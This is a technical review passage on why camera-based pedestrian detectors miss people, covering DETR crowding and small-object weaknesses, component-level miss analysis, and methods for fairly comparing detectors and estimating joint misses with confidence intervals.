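DETR can miss a person if none of its queries predicts a box for them, or if one does but gives it too low a score. Carion and colleagues tested DETR on artificial images containing a grid of copies of the same object. It found every copy when there were up to 50, but only 30 on average when there were 100, the same as its number of queries. These images were very unlike its training data, and few streets have 100 pedestrians in view, so competition for queries within a small group is probably the greater concern.

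Lin and colleagues studied crowds by training detectors on CrowdHuman, using 400 queries for the transformer models. The queries start evenly spread over the image, but people cluster. In dense clusters, some people had no query while others had more than three. About 35% of the positions a query drew information from were outside its own person's box, and 70% of those were in a neighbour's box.

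The log-average miss rate, which averages a detector's miss rate over operating points from 0.01 to 1 false alarm per image, was 50.4% for Faster R-CNN, 80.6% for DETR and 54.0% for Deformable DETR, an early successor of DETR. The two DETR models do without NMS, but that wasn't enough to solve crowding. Deformable DETR did have better average precision than Faster R-CNN (86.7 against 85.0), a score that summarises performance over all confidence thresholds, so the two are closer overall than on miss rate alone.

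Duplicates can also return in crowds. In *Progressive End-to-End Object Detection in Crowded Scenes*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that query-based detectors often predict the same person several times. Duplicates are false alarms, but they can cause misses indirectly. If a tester allows every detector the same number of false alarms, a detector that produces duplicates needs a higher score threshold, which removes people with low scores. Zheng and colleagues' method accepts the high-scoring predictions first, then gives the remaining queries information about those predictions so that they can lower their scores for people already found.

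DETR's other weakness is small people. Carion and colleagues compared DETR on COCO, a benchmark of everyday objects, with a Faster R-CNN that had the same backbone but trained for about 109 passes through the images instead of DETR's 500. Both had an average precision of 42.0, but DETR scored lower on small objects (20.5 against 26.6) and higher on large ones (61.1 against 53.4). A finer feature map would help with small objects but take much more computation, because attention compares every cell with every other. Halving the spacing between cells gives four times as many cells and sixteen times as many comparisons.

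### What later DETR variants changed

*Deformable DETR* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2020) reduced the computation needed for fine maps by having each query sample only a few points from maps of several resolutions, which improved results on small objects in particular. The paper also introduced a version that generates region proposals first, and that version can again miss a person if no proposal covers them.

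Other variants changed how they match queries to objects. H-DETR and Group DETR let several queries learn from the same object during training but keep one-to-one matching at inference. *NMS Strikes Back* (Ouyang-Zhang, Cho and colleagues, 2022) trained a Deformable DETR with the assignment rule of conventional detectors, followed by NMS. This beat one-to-one matching by up to 2.5 points of average precision, but using NMS means the detector can lose people to suppression.

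RT-DETR, designed for real-time use, selects its starting queries from the image and has a lighter encoder, the part that refines the feature maps. *WUTDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting ships, warns that the lighter encoder may do worse in severe crowding or among dense small objects. *Enabling Fully Integer-Only Inference for Lightweight Detection Transformers* (2026) describes variants such as UAV-DETR and SO-DETR that target small objects in aerial images. *MDS-DETR* (2026) adds a "masked duplicate suppressor" to reduce duplicate detections. Because transformer detectors vary this much, a tester trying to predict their misses needs to know the resolution of the feature maps, how the model chooses its queries and whether it uses NMS.

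### Tracing a miss to a component

Miller and colleagues looked inside detectors to find which component was responsible for each miss. They tested Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both with a ResNet-50 backbone and a feature pyramid. For every missed object, their algorithm goes through the following checks and stops at the first that applies:

1. A refined box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object and a score of at least 0.3 for the correct class. The detector had found the object, but NMS removed the box. They call this "classifier calibration", because the better-placed box should have had the higher score.
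2. A refined box fits the object, but only a wrong class reaches 0.3 ("interclass classification").
3. A refined box fits, but no class reaches 0.3 ("background classification").
4. No refined box fits, but an original proposal did ("regressor").
5. No proposal fits ("proposal process").

For a one-stage detector, the anchors count as the proposals. The first check would also include misses where non-maximum suppression (NMS) deleted a person's correct box because it overlapped a neighbour's box, although the name "classifier calibration" suggests a different cause.

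The table gives the share of each detector's misses on COCO and on ExDark, a set of low-light pictures from the web.

| Mechanism | Faster R-CNN, COCO | RetinaNet, COCO | Faster R-CNN, ExDark | RetinaNet, ExDark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal process | 20.0% | 5.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Regressor | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Background classification | 58.2% | 77.9% | 54.0% | 66.9% |
| Interclass classification | 12.2% | 9.5% | 23.0% | 20.4% |
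| Classifier calibration | 7.1% | 6.6% | 13.6% | 12.7% |

As their designs would suggest, Faster R-CNN loses more objects at the proposal step, while RetinaNet, which has no such filter, loses more to the background class. Of all objects in COCO, Faster R-CNN lost about 6% for lack of a proposal and 17% to the background class, and RetinaNet lost about 2% and 25%. Some of these could be the same objects, lost at different steps. Miller and colleagues didn't compare the two detectors object by object, so these figures don't show whether they share their misses.

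The mix of mechanisms changed more with the dataset than with the detector. On images from robots exploring underground, background classification caused 83% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95% of RetinaNet's. On images of someone rotating household objects in front of a robot, interclass classification was the most common mechanism for both detectors. Interclass classification can't occur in a detector whose only class is pedestrians, so these proportions won't carry over directly to pedestrian detection.

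*Why Object Detectors Fail*, a follow-up by Miller, Goode and colleagues, linked the mechanisms to properties of the objects. For both detectors, misses from the proposal and regressor steps tended to involve small objects in nearly all of the five datasets. Background classification accounted for a larger share of misses when objects were camouflaged. Low light seemed to increase the number of misses without changing their causes much. Faster R-CNN missed 28.5% of objects in the low-light dataset ExDark and 11.5% in Pascal VOC, an older benchmark with ordinary lighting, but the mix of mechanisms was very similar.

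A detector's output doesn't reliably show which component failed. Miller and colleagues sorted the COCO misses by output alone, and about 40% involved a badly placed box. The regressor, however, was responsible for at most 2.5%. Most of the others came from the classifier or its scores.

They left transformer detectors to future work. A tester could adapt the method to a transformer detector without proposals or NMS by checking the final boxes from every query, including low-scoring ones. If one of these boxes fits the missed person, the detector scored it too low. If none does, either no query responded to the person or one did but its box was badly placed.

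### What the designs have in common

All the designs start from the same camera pixels and reduce them to a coarser grid before looking for people, though a feature pyramid keeps more of the detail.

Different designs also often use the same backbone. Carion and colleagues used ResNet-50 for DETR, and Miller and colleagues used it for both of their detectors. Developers usually start from a backbone already trained to classify images. Miller and colleagues found that switching to a larger backbone hardly changed the mix of mechanisms. The backbone may still affect which people a detector misses, because two detectors can miss different people through the same mix of mechanisms.

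Training data also influences which pedestrians detectors of every design miss. If annotators overlooked people in dark doorways, every detector trained on their annotations learned to treat such people as background. Hasan and colleagues count 0.32 people per image in Caltech and 6.5 in CityPersons, both driving datasets, but 22.6 in CrowdHuman, so a detector trained only on Caltech will see very few crowds. Caltech and CityPersons also give every annotated box the same proportions, whatever the person's posture, so even a detector without anchors would rarely learn from them to output a wide box.

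### Predictions for a comparison

These shared and separate steps lead to the following predictions for detectors with the same training data.

| Attribute | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | All designs weak, the original DETR most of all | The person covers few cells of the feature map, and DETR has only a coarse one |
| Heavy occlusion by objects | All designs weak | Little of the body is visible, and the detector must guess the rest of the box |
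| Low contrast | All designs weak | Proposals, classifiers and queries all depend on features that separate a person from the background |
| Crowding | Depends on design | NMS deletes boxes on close neighbours, while queries compete or duplicate one another |
| Unusual box shape | Depends on design | Anchors have preset shapes, while grid points and queries do not |

Testing the prediction about crowding requires a more precise label than "occluded". A car bonnet in front of a child hides information that every design needs. An adult in front of another adult does too, but also adds a second box, which can lead NMS to discard one of the two. If a test groups these cases together, the information loss that affects every design may hide the differences between them. A tester can separate the cases using only the annotations, by finding people whose full-body box has an IoU above 0.5 with a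 neighbour's.

When one pedestrian partly hides another, two detectors that use NMS will tend to miss the same person, the one behind, provided that both give the person in front the higher score. Pairing one of them with a transformer detector that doesn't use NMS should reduce how often both miss the same person, even if both have a high miss rate in crowds.

The prediction for unusual shapes is harder to test. In a dataset whose boxes all have the same proportions, a crouching adult gets the same shape of box as a standing one, so the annotations can't be used to measure a detector's difficulty with wide boxes. Testing it requires boxes that follow each person's outline, and enough people who are crouching, sitting or lying down to estimate a miss rate.

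## Setting up a fair comparison

Two detectors can get different results because of their designs or because of how they were tested. To tell these causes apart, a tester has to choose which pedestrians to include, decide what may differ between the detectors, match their operating points, use one rule for matching detections to pedestrians, label each pedestrian's attributes and record each detector's result for every pedestrian.

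### Use the same pedestrians

Testers should run every detector on the same scenes and score it against the same list of annotated people. Otherwise, a detector tested on emptier streets may look better than one tested on crowded streets.

Scoring detectors against a shared list of pedestrians is harder when the detectors have different views. Nagao and Machida mounted five cameras side by side on a simulated car, ran the same YOLO model on each and scored all the detections against the objects visible from the middle camera. Mean average precision was 0.52 for the middle camera and 0.21 for the one 60 centimetres to its left, because some objects appeared shifted or hidden from there. Since the model was the same, the drop can't be attributed to a difference in design. In a camera and lidar comparison, a person hidden from one sensor should stay on the list, marked as hidden from that sensor,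 because the vehicle still needs one of its sensors to find them.

The tester must also keep the test images out of every detector's development, including the choice of its threshold. Because the annotations for the official CityPersons test images aren't public, Smajić (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors*, used the official validation images as the test set and held back 300 training images for choosing thresholds. Feifel and colleagues used one set of validation images both to pick the best version of each network and to produce their results, so those results probably look slightly too good.

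### Decide what may differ

A buyer can test two finished detectors as they are to see whether they miss the same people. A tester who wants to know whether architecture explains the result needs detectors that differ only in architecture. Nagao and Machida compared 21 pairs of detectors, but their SSD had a different backbone from their RetinaNet and FCOS, so a good score for a pair can't be attributed to architecture alone.

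Smajić gave six detectors the same ResNet-50 backbone with the same pretraining. The learning rates still varied, and on synthetic images the final FCOS trained on every pedestrian, while the other five trained without those who were tiny, almost fully hidden or more than 75 metres away. Such differences are hard to avoid entirely, because settings that suit one design can make another fail to train. A reasonable rule is to give each design the same data and the same amount of tuning.

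Training data can change a detector's attribute profile even when the architecture stays the same. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested a small YOLO model before and after extra training on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.25, the two versions missed similar shares of people, 20% and 23%. But a hidden left ankle was associated with a miss rate 33 percentage points higher in the original version and 21 points higher in the retrained one. If the two versions had also had different architectures, a tester could easily have credited the architecture with the smaller gap.

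Chance variation between training runs can also change which detector scores better. Feifel and colleagues trained detectors with four different feature extractors, 11 times each. One extractor had an average log-average miss rate of 11.6% and another averaged 11.0%, but the first one's best run reached 10.9%, so a single run of each could have ranked them in the wrong order.

A small factorial design can separate these influences. A tester could use every combination of two architectures (Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR), two backbones (ResNet-50 and HRNet) and two sets of training images from different cities, with the same pretraining images throughout. Training each of the eight combinations twice, from different random starts, gives 16 detectors, or 120 pairs to compare.

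| What differs within the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Random start only | 8 |
| Architecture only | 16 |
| Backbone only | 16 |
| Training images only | 16 |
| Two or three of these factors | 64 |

The baseline is the average phi for pairs of detectors that differ only in their random start. Suppose it is 0.60. If the average for pairs with different architectures is 0.58, changing the architecture has barely reduced the overlap in misses. If that average is 0.35, the change has reduced the overlap a lot. The tester should compare these averages at equal overall miss rates, because unequal rates lower the maximum possible phi.

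If 16 detectors are too many, using the same backbone for all of them halves the number. The training images are still worth varying, because they mattered more than architecture in Gottschalk and colleagues' character-recognition experiments. But each detector then trains on only part of the available images, so it will be weaker than one built for a vehicle.

### Match the operating points

Detectors use the confidence scale differently. A copy of a detector that output the same boxes with every score halved would miss more people than the original if both ran at a threshold of 0.4, because it would keep only the boxes that the original scored at 0.8 or higher. At a threshold of 0.2, the copy would miss exactly the same people as the original does at 0.4.

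Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, and their results show how a fixed threshold can create a false difference in attribute profiles. They compared people standing with their legs together and people whose legs were apart or bent.

| Detector | Threshold | Overall miss rate | Extra misses, legs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2DNet | 0.25 | 11.4% | 2.9 points |
| MGAN | 0.25 | 41.9% | 10.5 points |
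| F2DNet | 0.75 | 39.5% | 10.8 points |

With both detectors at a threshold of 0.25, MGAN's weakness looks more than three times as large as F2DNet's. Raising F2DNet's threshold to 0.75 brings their overall miss rates close together, and the difference in weakness disappears.

Two detectors can still have very different miss rates when each runs at its own "best" threshold. Smajić chose the threshold that maximised each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of people found. On CityPersons, this was 0.20 for SSD, which then found 56% of the pedestrians included in the evaluation, and 0.85 for Faster R-CNN, which found 80%. With miss rates of 44% and 20%, phi can't exceed about 0.56.

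A summary over many thresholds can't replace matching either. On the same images, Faster R-CNN had a log-average miss rate of 61% and FCOS had 38%, but at their chosen thresholds both found about 80% of the people. Smajić attributes such disagreements to averaging over many thresholds, since a vehicle runs at only one.

One of two good ways to match detectors is to allow each the same number of false alarms per image. This suits a claim about a vehicle, because false alarms limit how low its thresholds can go. With 2,000 tuning images and a limit of 0.1 false alarms per image, each detector may produce 200. The tester ranks each detector's false alarms from highest score to lowest and sets its threshold just below the 200th score.

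The alternative is to set the thresholds so that every detector has the same overall miss rate. This suits a comparison of attribute profiles because it removes the effect seen with F2DNet and MGAN. However, one detector may produce many more false alarms than another at that rate. Reporting both versions takes little extra work, and a finding that holds in only one of them is suspect.

To match trained models, the tester has to set each one's threshold separately. Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which each detector missed the fewest nearby, clearly visible people, and that threshold varied greatly even between training runs of the same design.

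The comparison also depends on which false alarms count. The usual limit includes duplicate and badly placed boxes on real people. Feifel and colleagues also calculated miss rates at equal numbers of ghost detections, which are false alarms with no pedestrian nearby. One feature extractor ranked second of four on the standard benchmark but last for close, clearly visible people when only ghost detections counted.

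### Fix the matching rule and ignored regions

The rule for matching boxes to people affects both misses and false alarms, so the tester has to reset the thresholds whenever the rule changes. Smajić required an IoU of only 0.25, arguing that detectors have difficulty predicting the full box of a half-hidden person and that finding someone matters more than placing the box exactly. Under this rule, the box on the top 45 pixels of the child between the parked cars would count as a detection instead of a miss.

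Rules also differ in how they assign boxes in a crowd. Feifel and colleagues count a clearly visible person as found if any box overlaps them enough, even if the same box fits a heavily hidden neighbour better. Under a strict one-to-one rule, the box could be matched to the neighbour and the visible person counted as missed.

One-to-one matching can hide an error that two detectors share. Suppose a couple walk so close together that each detector draws one box for both of them. If one detector's box fits the left person slightly better and the other's fits the right person better, the test records one miss for each detector but no joint miss, even though both detectors mistook two people for one. Listing closely overlapping people separately makes such cases easy to check.

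Many datasets mark ignored regions, such as a distant crowd where annotators didn't draw individual boxes. Evaluations usually count a detection there as neither a success nor a false alarm. Smajić dropped the ignored regions of CityPersons but allowed several detections to match one annotation marked as a group.

Dropping the regions can penalise a detector for finding real people. If 80 of its 200 permitted false alarms are detections of people in distant crowds, only 120 remain for actual errors, so its threshold has to rise and it will miss more people elsewhere. For the same reason, a box on an annotated person whom the test excludes as too small or too hidden shouldn't count as a false alarm.

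### Label attributes for each person

Some attributes describe the person, such as height in pixels, and others describe the whole image, such as fog. Smajić recorded 21 attributes of both kinds. Storing measurements, such as "40% hidden", is better than storing categories, such as "occluded", because another tester can then group the people differently.

Many attributes are estimates. CityPersons doesn't record how much of each person is hidden, so Smajić trained a model on synthetic images to predict it. Its predictions were off by an average of about 10 percentage points on other synthetic images, but nobody could check them on the real CityPersons images. Khoshkdahan and colleagues calculated leg position from annotated joints, which can fail to detect a knee bent towards the camera.

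If a tester knows how often the labels are wrong, Gannamaneni and colleagues give a formula for correcting the miss rates. Let *p* be the share of people labelled as occluded who really are, and *q* the share of people labelled as unoccluded who really are. If *x* and *y* are the measured miss rates of the two groups, the corrected rate for occluded people is

(*xq* − *y*(1 − *p*)) / (*p* + *q* − 1)

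Suppose the labels are right for 80% of the people marked as occluded and 98% of the others, and the measured miss rates are 32.8% and 4.72%. The formula then gives a corrected miss rate for occluded people of 0.312 / 0.78, or 40%. It assumes that labelling errors are independent of the detector's errors. This assumption can fail because small, dark or heavily hidden figures are hard for both a labelling model and a detector. Gannamaneni and colleagues add terms to the formula for cases where the errors are dependent.

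### Store a result for each person and detector

To count joint misses, the tester needs one row for each annotated person in each frame. Storing the score of the matching detection is more useful than storing only a hit or miss. The rows below are invented.

| Track | Frame | Height | Visible | Score, detector 1 | Score, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (child) | 204 | 100 pixels | 60% | 0.35 | none |
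| 17 (child) | 205 | 102 pixels | 65% | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 18 (adult) | 204 | 140 pixels | 100% | 0.91 | 0.66 |

With thresholds of 0.40 and 0.20, both detectors miss the child in frame 204, but only detector 2 misses her in frame 205. Anyone can change the thresholds later without running the detectors again. Because matching goes from the highest score to the lowest, removing low-scoring boxes doesn't affect the matches of higher-scoring boxes.

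The track number identifies the same person across frames. Without it, nobody can tell whether 50 joint misses are 50 people or one person in 50 frames.

### How annotation errors create agreement

If an annotator draws a pedestrian box round a shop mannequin, every good detector will ignore the mannequin and the test will record a miss for each one. A badly placed box on a real person has the same effect if no correct detection overlaps it enough to count as a match.

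A few such annotation errors can make independent detectors look dependent. Suppose 980 of 1,000 annotations are correct and two detectors each miss 10% of those people independently, which gives about 10 joint misses. The other 20 annotations are wrong, and both detectors "miss" all of them. Each detector then has 118 recorded misses. About 30 of these are joint misses, whereas independence would predict 14, so phi is 0.15 instead of 0.

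This distortion gets worse as detectors improve. If each detector missed only 2% of the real people, the same 20 errors would raise phi to about 0.5.

A wrong attribute label distorts both detectors' attribute profiles in the same direction. For example, annotators might label clothing as dark whenever a person is too far away for them to see its colour. Detectors of any design tend to miss distant people, so they would all appear weak on dark clothing, whether or not its colour affects them.

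If the annotations leave out a person, that person isn't in the table, so a miss by both detectors goes uncounted. If a detector finds the person, the detection counts as a false alarm, and matching the detectors by false alarms then raises that detector's threshold.

Such errors occur in widely used datasets. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (2023) reports significant numbers of them in COCO, Pascal VOC and the driving dataset KITTI. In a small check of 64 images, *Accelerating deep neural networks for efficient scene understanding in automotive cyber-physical systems* (2021) found that in half of the detectors' apparent errors, the detector had located the object, but the object had no annotation or there was a problem with the box.

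Missing annotations can be corrected. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a search for pedestrians missing from KITTI's annotations. Experts then checked 200 random images with the corrected annotations and found only two people who might still be unannotated.

Joint misses are usually few, so a tester can inspect all of them. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) is a useful model, as it sorted 148 misses and 402 false alarms from one detector by type. But if the tester checks only joint misses, deleting bad annotations can only reduce the apparent overlap. It is fairer to mix the joint misses with a random sample of other annotations and hide the detectors' results from the person checking.

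### Uncertainty in joint misses

Suppose a slice contains 200 different pedestrians, with the following results.

| | Detector 2 misses | Detector 2 finds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 misses | 16 | 24 |
| Detector 1 finds | 24 | 136 |

Each detector misses 40 people, or 20%. If the misses were independent, we would expect 200 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 8 joint misses, half the 16 observed. Phi is (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.25. The chi-squared statistic, which tests for independence, equals the number of people times phi squared, so it is 200 × 0.0625 = 12.5. Under independence, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 12.5 about four times in 10,000.

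The evidence for dependence is therefore strong, but the size of the dependence is uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.09 to 0.41 for phi and 5% to 13% for the joint miss rate.

These calculations assume that the 200 rows are independent samples. Successive frames of one person usually aren't, because clothing, lighting and whatever hides the person hardly change between them. Suppose the slice contains 50 people in four frames each, and each detector gives the same result in all four frames of a person. Phi is still 0.25, but chi-squared falls to 50 × 0.0625 = 3.1, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. The interval for phi doubles in width and includes zero.

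The effect can be much larger in long recordings. *You Should Be Properly Scoring Your Odometry* (2026), a paper on estimating a vehicle's own movement, gives an example of 1,000 successive scans in which the errors of neighbouring scans have a correlation of 0.99. The correct confidence interval is thirteen times as wide as one calculated as if the scans were independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors in language-model tests were up to three times as large after adjusting for related questions.

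To allow for repeated frames, a tester can resample whole tracks:

1. List all the tracks in the slice.
2. Draw the same number of tracks at random, allowing repeats.
3. Take every row from each track drawn, and take them twice if the track came up twice.
4. Calculate the joint miss rate and phi from these rows.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

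This method, called a cluster bootstrap, keeps each person's frames together and both detectors' results in the same row. It also works for kappa. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends resampling for kappa and notes that several earlier studies gave no confidence intervals. Geirhos and colleagues point out that later work showed Cohen's original formula for the interval to be wrong.

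Tracks may be too small a unit to resample, because people in one street share the same light and weather. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) resampled 704 whole videos instead of their nearly 27,000 trials, which made the intervals up to 2.12 times as wide. A tester can resample tracks, then whole recordings, and use recordings if they give a wider interval. With only a handful of recordings, though, the interval becomes unreliable.

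Resampling can't measure the uncertainty when there are no joint misses, because every new sample will also have none. Finding no joint misses among 150 separate people is still consistent with a true joint miss rate of about 2%, since at that rate the probability of finding none is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. When there are no joint misses, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of people, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 people without a joint miss. If the 150 rows came from only 50 people, the limit would be about 6%.

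In large tests, by contrast, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note this problem in their test of almost 195,000 pedestrians, so they also report the size of each difference.

### Checklist for judging a comparison

| Check | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did all detectors face the same people, in scenes new to them? | The miss rates are not comparable. |
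| Do the detectors share a backbone, pretraining and training data? | The result applies to these detectors, not to their designs. |
| Did the testers train each design more than once? | A small difference may be due to chance. |
| Did they match false alarms or overall miss rates? | Differences between profiles may come from the thresholds. |
| Did they use one matching rule and one treatment of ignored regions? | Some misses and false alarms may come from the scoring. |
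| Did they check a sample of the attribute labels? | A shared weakness may come from wrong labels. |
| Did they count joint misses person by person? | The comparison can show shared weak attributes but not shared misses. |
| Did someone inspect the joint misses? | Annotation errors may explain part of the overlap. |
| Do the confidence intervals allow for repeated frames? | The intervals are probably too narrow. |
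| Do they give the number of separate people in each slice? | A finding of no joint misses is impossible to interpret. |

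## Results for size, occlusion and image quality

In *Pedestrian Detection: An Evaluation of the State of the Art*, Dollár, Wojek and colleagues (2012) tested sixteen camera detectors on Caltech, a dataset of video from a car in Los Angeles, before neural networks became the dominant approach. All sixteen did worse on people 30 to 80 pixels tall than on taller people, and worse on partly hidden people than on people in full view. The best detector for people at least 80 pixels tall had a log-average miss rate of 22% for that group and 80% for people 30 to 80 pixels tall. No detector had a miss rate below 77% for the 30-to-80-pixel group. At 55 km/h, a person 80 pixels tall is only 1.5 seconds away and a person 30 pixels tall is 4 seconds away, so a vehicle needs to detect people in this range.

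Some of the sixteen detectors searched for parts of the body separately. This did not help with partial occlusion, although it should have helped when, for example, a car hid the legs. Partial occlusion raised the log-average miss rate from 61% to 81% for one part-based detector, and from 54% to 73% for one that searched for the whole body at once.

Nearly all of the sixteen detectors used the same kind of feature, histograms of edge directions, and most had learned from the same training images. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that size and occlusion are hard for any design.

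People who appear small in street images are often also blurred or badly exposed, so size might not be the cause of the misses. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* tested this on Checkerboards, the best detector on Caltech at the time. Low-scoring detections were no blurrier than others and had no less contrast, so the paper attributes the misses to the small number of pixels. In the same paper, experts who marked the pedestrians in the same single frames had a log-average miss rate of 5.6%, against 18.5% for Checkerboards, and did better in every size and occlusion group. Many of the people Checkerboards missed must therefore have been recognisable in the image, and another camera detector could in principle have found them.

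The dataset strongly influences which weakness stands out. In *An Exploration of Why and When Pedestrian Detection Fails*, Rajaram, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2015) tuned one detector design separately for Caltech and KITTI, then sorted its misses by likely cause. Small size was the main cause on Caltech and occlusion on KITTI. About 53% of the pedestrians in Caltech were under 50 pixels tall, compared with 21% in KITTI. A count of misses by cause therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the detector, which is a good reason to compare miss rates within slices instead.

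Rajaram and colleagues' count of misses by cause also depends on the order of their checks. They assigned each miss to the first cause that applied and checked occlusion before height, so a person who was both small and half hidden counted as occluded.

They also found that changing the detection threshold affects the two weaknesses differently. On Caltech, the detector gave small people low scores, so it found them once it was allowed more than one false alarm per image. It still almost never found occluded people. Two copies of this detector with different thresholds could therefore appear to have different weaknesses.

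### Six neural detectors and 21 attributes

Smajić's master's thesis, written in cooperation with Volkswagen, covers many more attributes. It compares three one-stage detectors (SSD300, RetinaNet and FCOS) with three two-stage detectors (Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and Keypoint R-CNN). Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN to also outline each person, and Keypoint R-CNN extends it to also locate each person's joints. All six have a ResNet-50 backbone.

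Most of the evidence comes from KI Absicherung, a set of computer-generated street scenes with 145,518 test images. The simulation recorded attributes such as fog and the exact share of each person that was hidden. The other test used 500 real images from CityPersons and excluded Keypoint R-CNN because it needs labels for body joints, which CityPersons lacks.

Smajić plotted the share of people each detector found against each attribute of a person, leaving out people more than 50 metres away. For attributes of a whole image, the plots show the F1 score, which also reflects false alarms. Smajić counted an attribute as a "performance limiting factor" if performance varied with it and a shortage of training examples didn't seem to be the root cause. Sixteen of the 21 attributes met this definition. The table gives the thesis's severity rating for each effect.

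| Attribute | Synthetic images | CityPersons |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, occlusion, boundary edge strength, box proportions | High | High |
| Box height | Medium | High |
| Fog | High | Not recorded |
| Number of visible pixels | None | High |
| Distance, edge strength of the background | Medium | Medium |
| Truncation by the image border | Medium | Not recorded |
| Crowding | Medium | None |
| Edge strength of the whole image | Low | Low |
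| Brightness of the person | Low | None |
| Sky, position of the sun, wet ground | Low | Not recorded |
| Lens flare, darkened image corners | None | Not recorded |
| Contrast of the image, contrast to background, brightness of the image | None | None |

Entropy measures how varied the pixels in a person's box are, so an even grey patch has low entropy. On the synthetic images, the detectors found none of the people with the lowest entropy, although few training examples had entropy that low. Boundary edge strength measures how sharply a person's outline stands out. For people with the faintest outlines, the share found dropped by 50% on both datasets, even though such people were common in the training images.

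On the synthetic images, occlusion had little effect on detection until about 40% of the person was hidden, roughly as much as for the child between the parked cars. Above 90%, the detectors found almost nobody. On CityPersons, performance fell more or less steadily from the start. The difference may come partly from the labels, because the occlusion values for CityPersons are estimates, and errors of 10 percentage points either way would make a sharp drop look gradual.

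Smajić attributes detectors' trouble with unusual box proportions at least partly to how rare such boxes are in the training data. FCOS has no anchors, so it should struggle less with these boxes than detectors with anchors, but Smajić doesn't describe it as an exception. If Smajić is right, adding crouching adults to the training images would improve their detection more than changing the detector's design.

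Contrast to background had no visible effect, although a faint outline had a strong one and low contrast should weaken every design. This may be because the measure compares the contrast within the figure with the contrast within the background, rather than capturing how well the figure stands out. A person in a plain dark coat against a plain pale wall might score close to zero despite having a very clear outline. A tester who wants to label low contrast should probably measure it along the outline.

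Many of these attributes overlap. A distant person has a shorter box and fewer visible pixels, and fog makes outlines fainter. Smajić examined one attribute at a time, so we can't tell from the ratings which of them causes the misses. The detectors did worst under a clear sky and about 5% better under a partly cloudy one, but Smajić suspects that some other property of those images explains the difference.

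### Fog, sun and darkness

Fog had the strongest effect of the weather attributes. The detectors' performance fell steadily as the simulated fog thickened, by more than 50% at the highest levels. Wet ground reduced performance by almost 10%, possibly because of reflections.

When the sun was very low and the image darker, performance fell by about 10%. The detectors also found over 30% fewer of the brightest people in the synthetic images, but brightness made no visible difference on CityPersons.

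These results are limited evidence about detection at night, because the synthetic scenes have three positions of the sun and all the CityPersons images were taken in daytime. The low-light test by Bouzoulas and colleagues, in which all three detector families did poorly, is more relevant.

### Where the six detectors differ

Smajić describes most effects for all the detectors together. The designs differ most clearly in how they are affected by truncation (when the image border cuts off part of a person) and by the number of visible pixels.

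When people were truncated, the share found fell by about 10% for the two-stage detectors and about 20% for the one-stage detectors. All three two-stage detectors are versions of Faster R-CNN, so this comparison is roughly between one two-stage design and three one-stage designs. Mask R-CNN and Keypoint R-CNN had much the same curves as Faster R-CNN for most attributes, even though they had learned additional tasks.

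On CityPersons, FCOS was far better than the other detectors at detecting people with few visible pixels. This advantage may come from its earlier training data rather than its lack of anchors. Only FCOS had been trained on synthetic pedestrians with fewer than 50 visible pixels, and each detector's training on CityPersons built on its earlier training.

Some differences between the datasets are larger than those between the detectors. Crowding reduced the share of people found by more than 30% on the synthetic images but had no clear effect on CityPersons. People very close to the camera were harder to detect than average on the synthetic images but the easiest to detect on CityPersons. Smajić warns that the CityPersons curves may be noisy because they are based on 500 images, so neither set of curves can replace a test on the roads where a vehicle will drive.

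Smajić also judged the curves by eye and left numerical measures of these relationships to future work. The study used a single backbone, so it can't show whether a different one would have changed the shared weaknesses. It included no transformer detector. All its detectors normally use NMS, so the crowding results can't show whether a detector without NMS would find a person standing behind another.

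### Four feature extractors on near and distant people

Feifel and colleagues compared detectors that differed only in the feature extractor, the part that Smajić held constant. A feature extractor consists of a backbone and the layers that combine its feature maps. Two of the four extractors share a ResNet-50 backbone but have different layers on top. The current version of the paper is recent, but Feifel and colleagues first presented these results at a workshop in 2022, so the detectors date from 2022 or earlier.

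The table gives each extractor's log-average miss rate, averaged over 11 training runs. "Near" is the foreground group of clearly visible people at least 190 pixels tall, and "distant" is clearly visible people below that height. In the last two columns, only ghost detections count as false alarms.

| Feature extractor | Near | Distant | Near, ghosts only | Distant, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
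| FPN-ResNet-50 | 4.5% | 12.4% | 1.9% | 6.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 5.2% | 11.2% | 2.2% | 6.3% |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 3.8% | 9.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% |

All four extractors are at least twice as bad on distant people as on near ones, but their profiles differ a little. FPN-ResNet-50 is the worst of the four on distant people but second best on near ones. CSP-ResNet-50, which has the same backbone, is better than FPN-ResNet-50 on distant people and worse on near ones. The layers on top of the backbone may therefore affect the profile too, though the two extractors' 95% confidence intervals for near people overlap slightly.

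Detectors rarely miss near people when the threshold is low enough. At a threshold of 0.01, 37 of the 44 trained detectors found all 348 near people in the test. With each detector at its best threshold for this group, the highest miss rate was 0.29%, or one person. The paper doesn't report whether the detectors that missed someone missed the same person, which a designer of redundant channels would want to know. These low miss rates came with false alarms, at best an average of 0.48 ghost detections per image.

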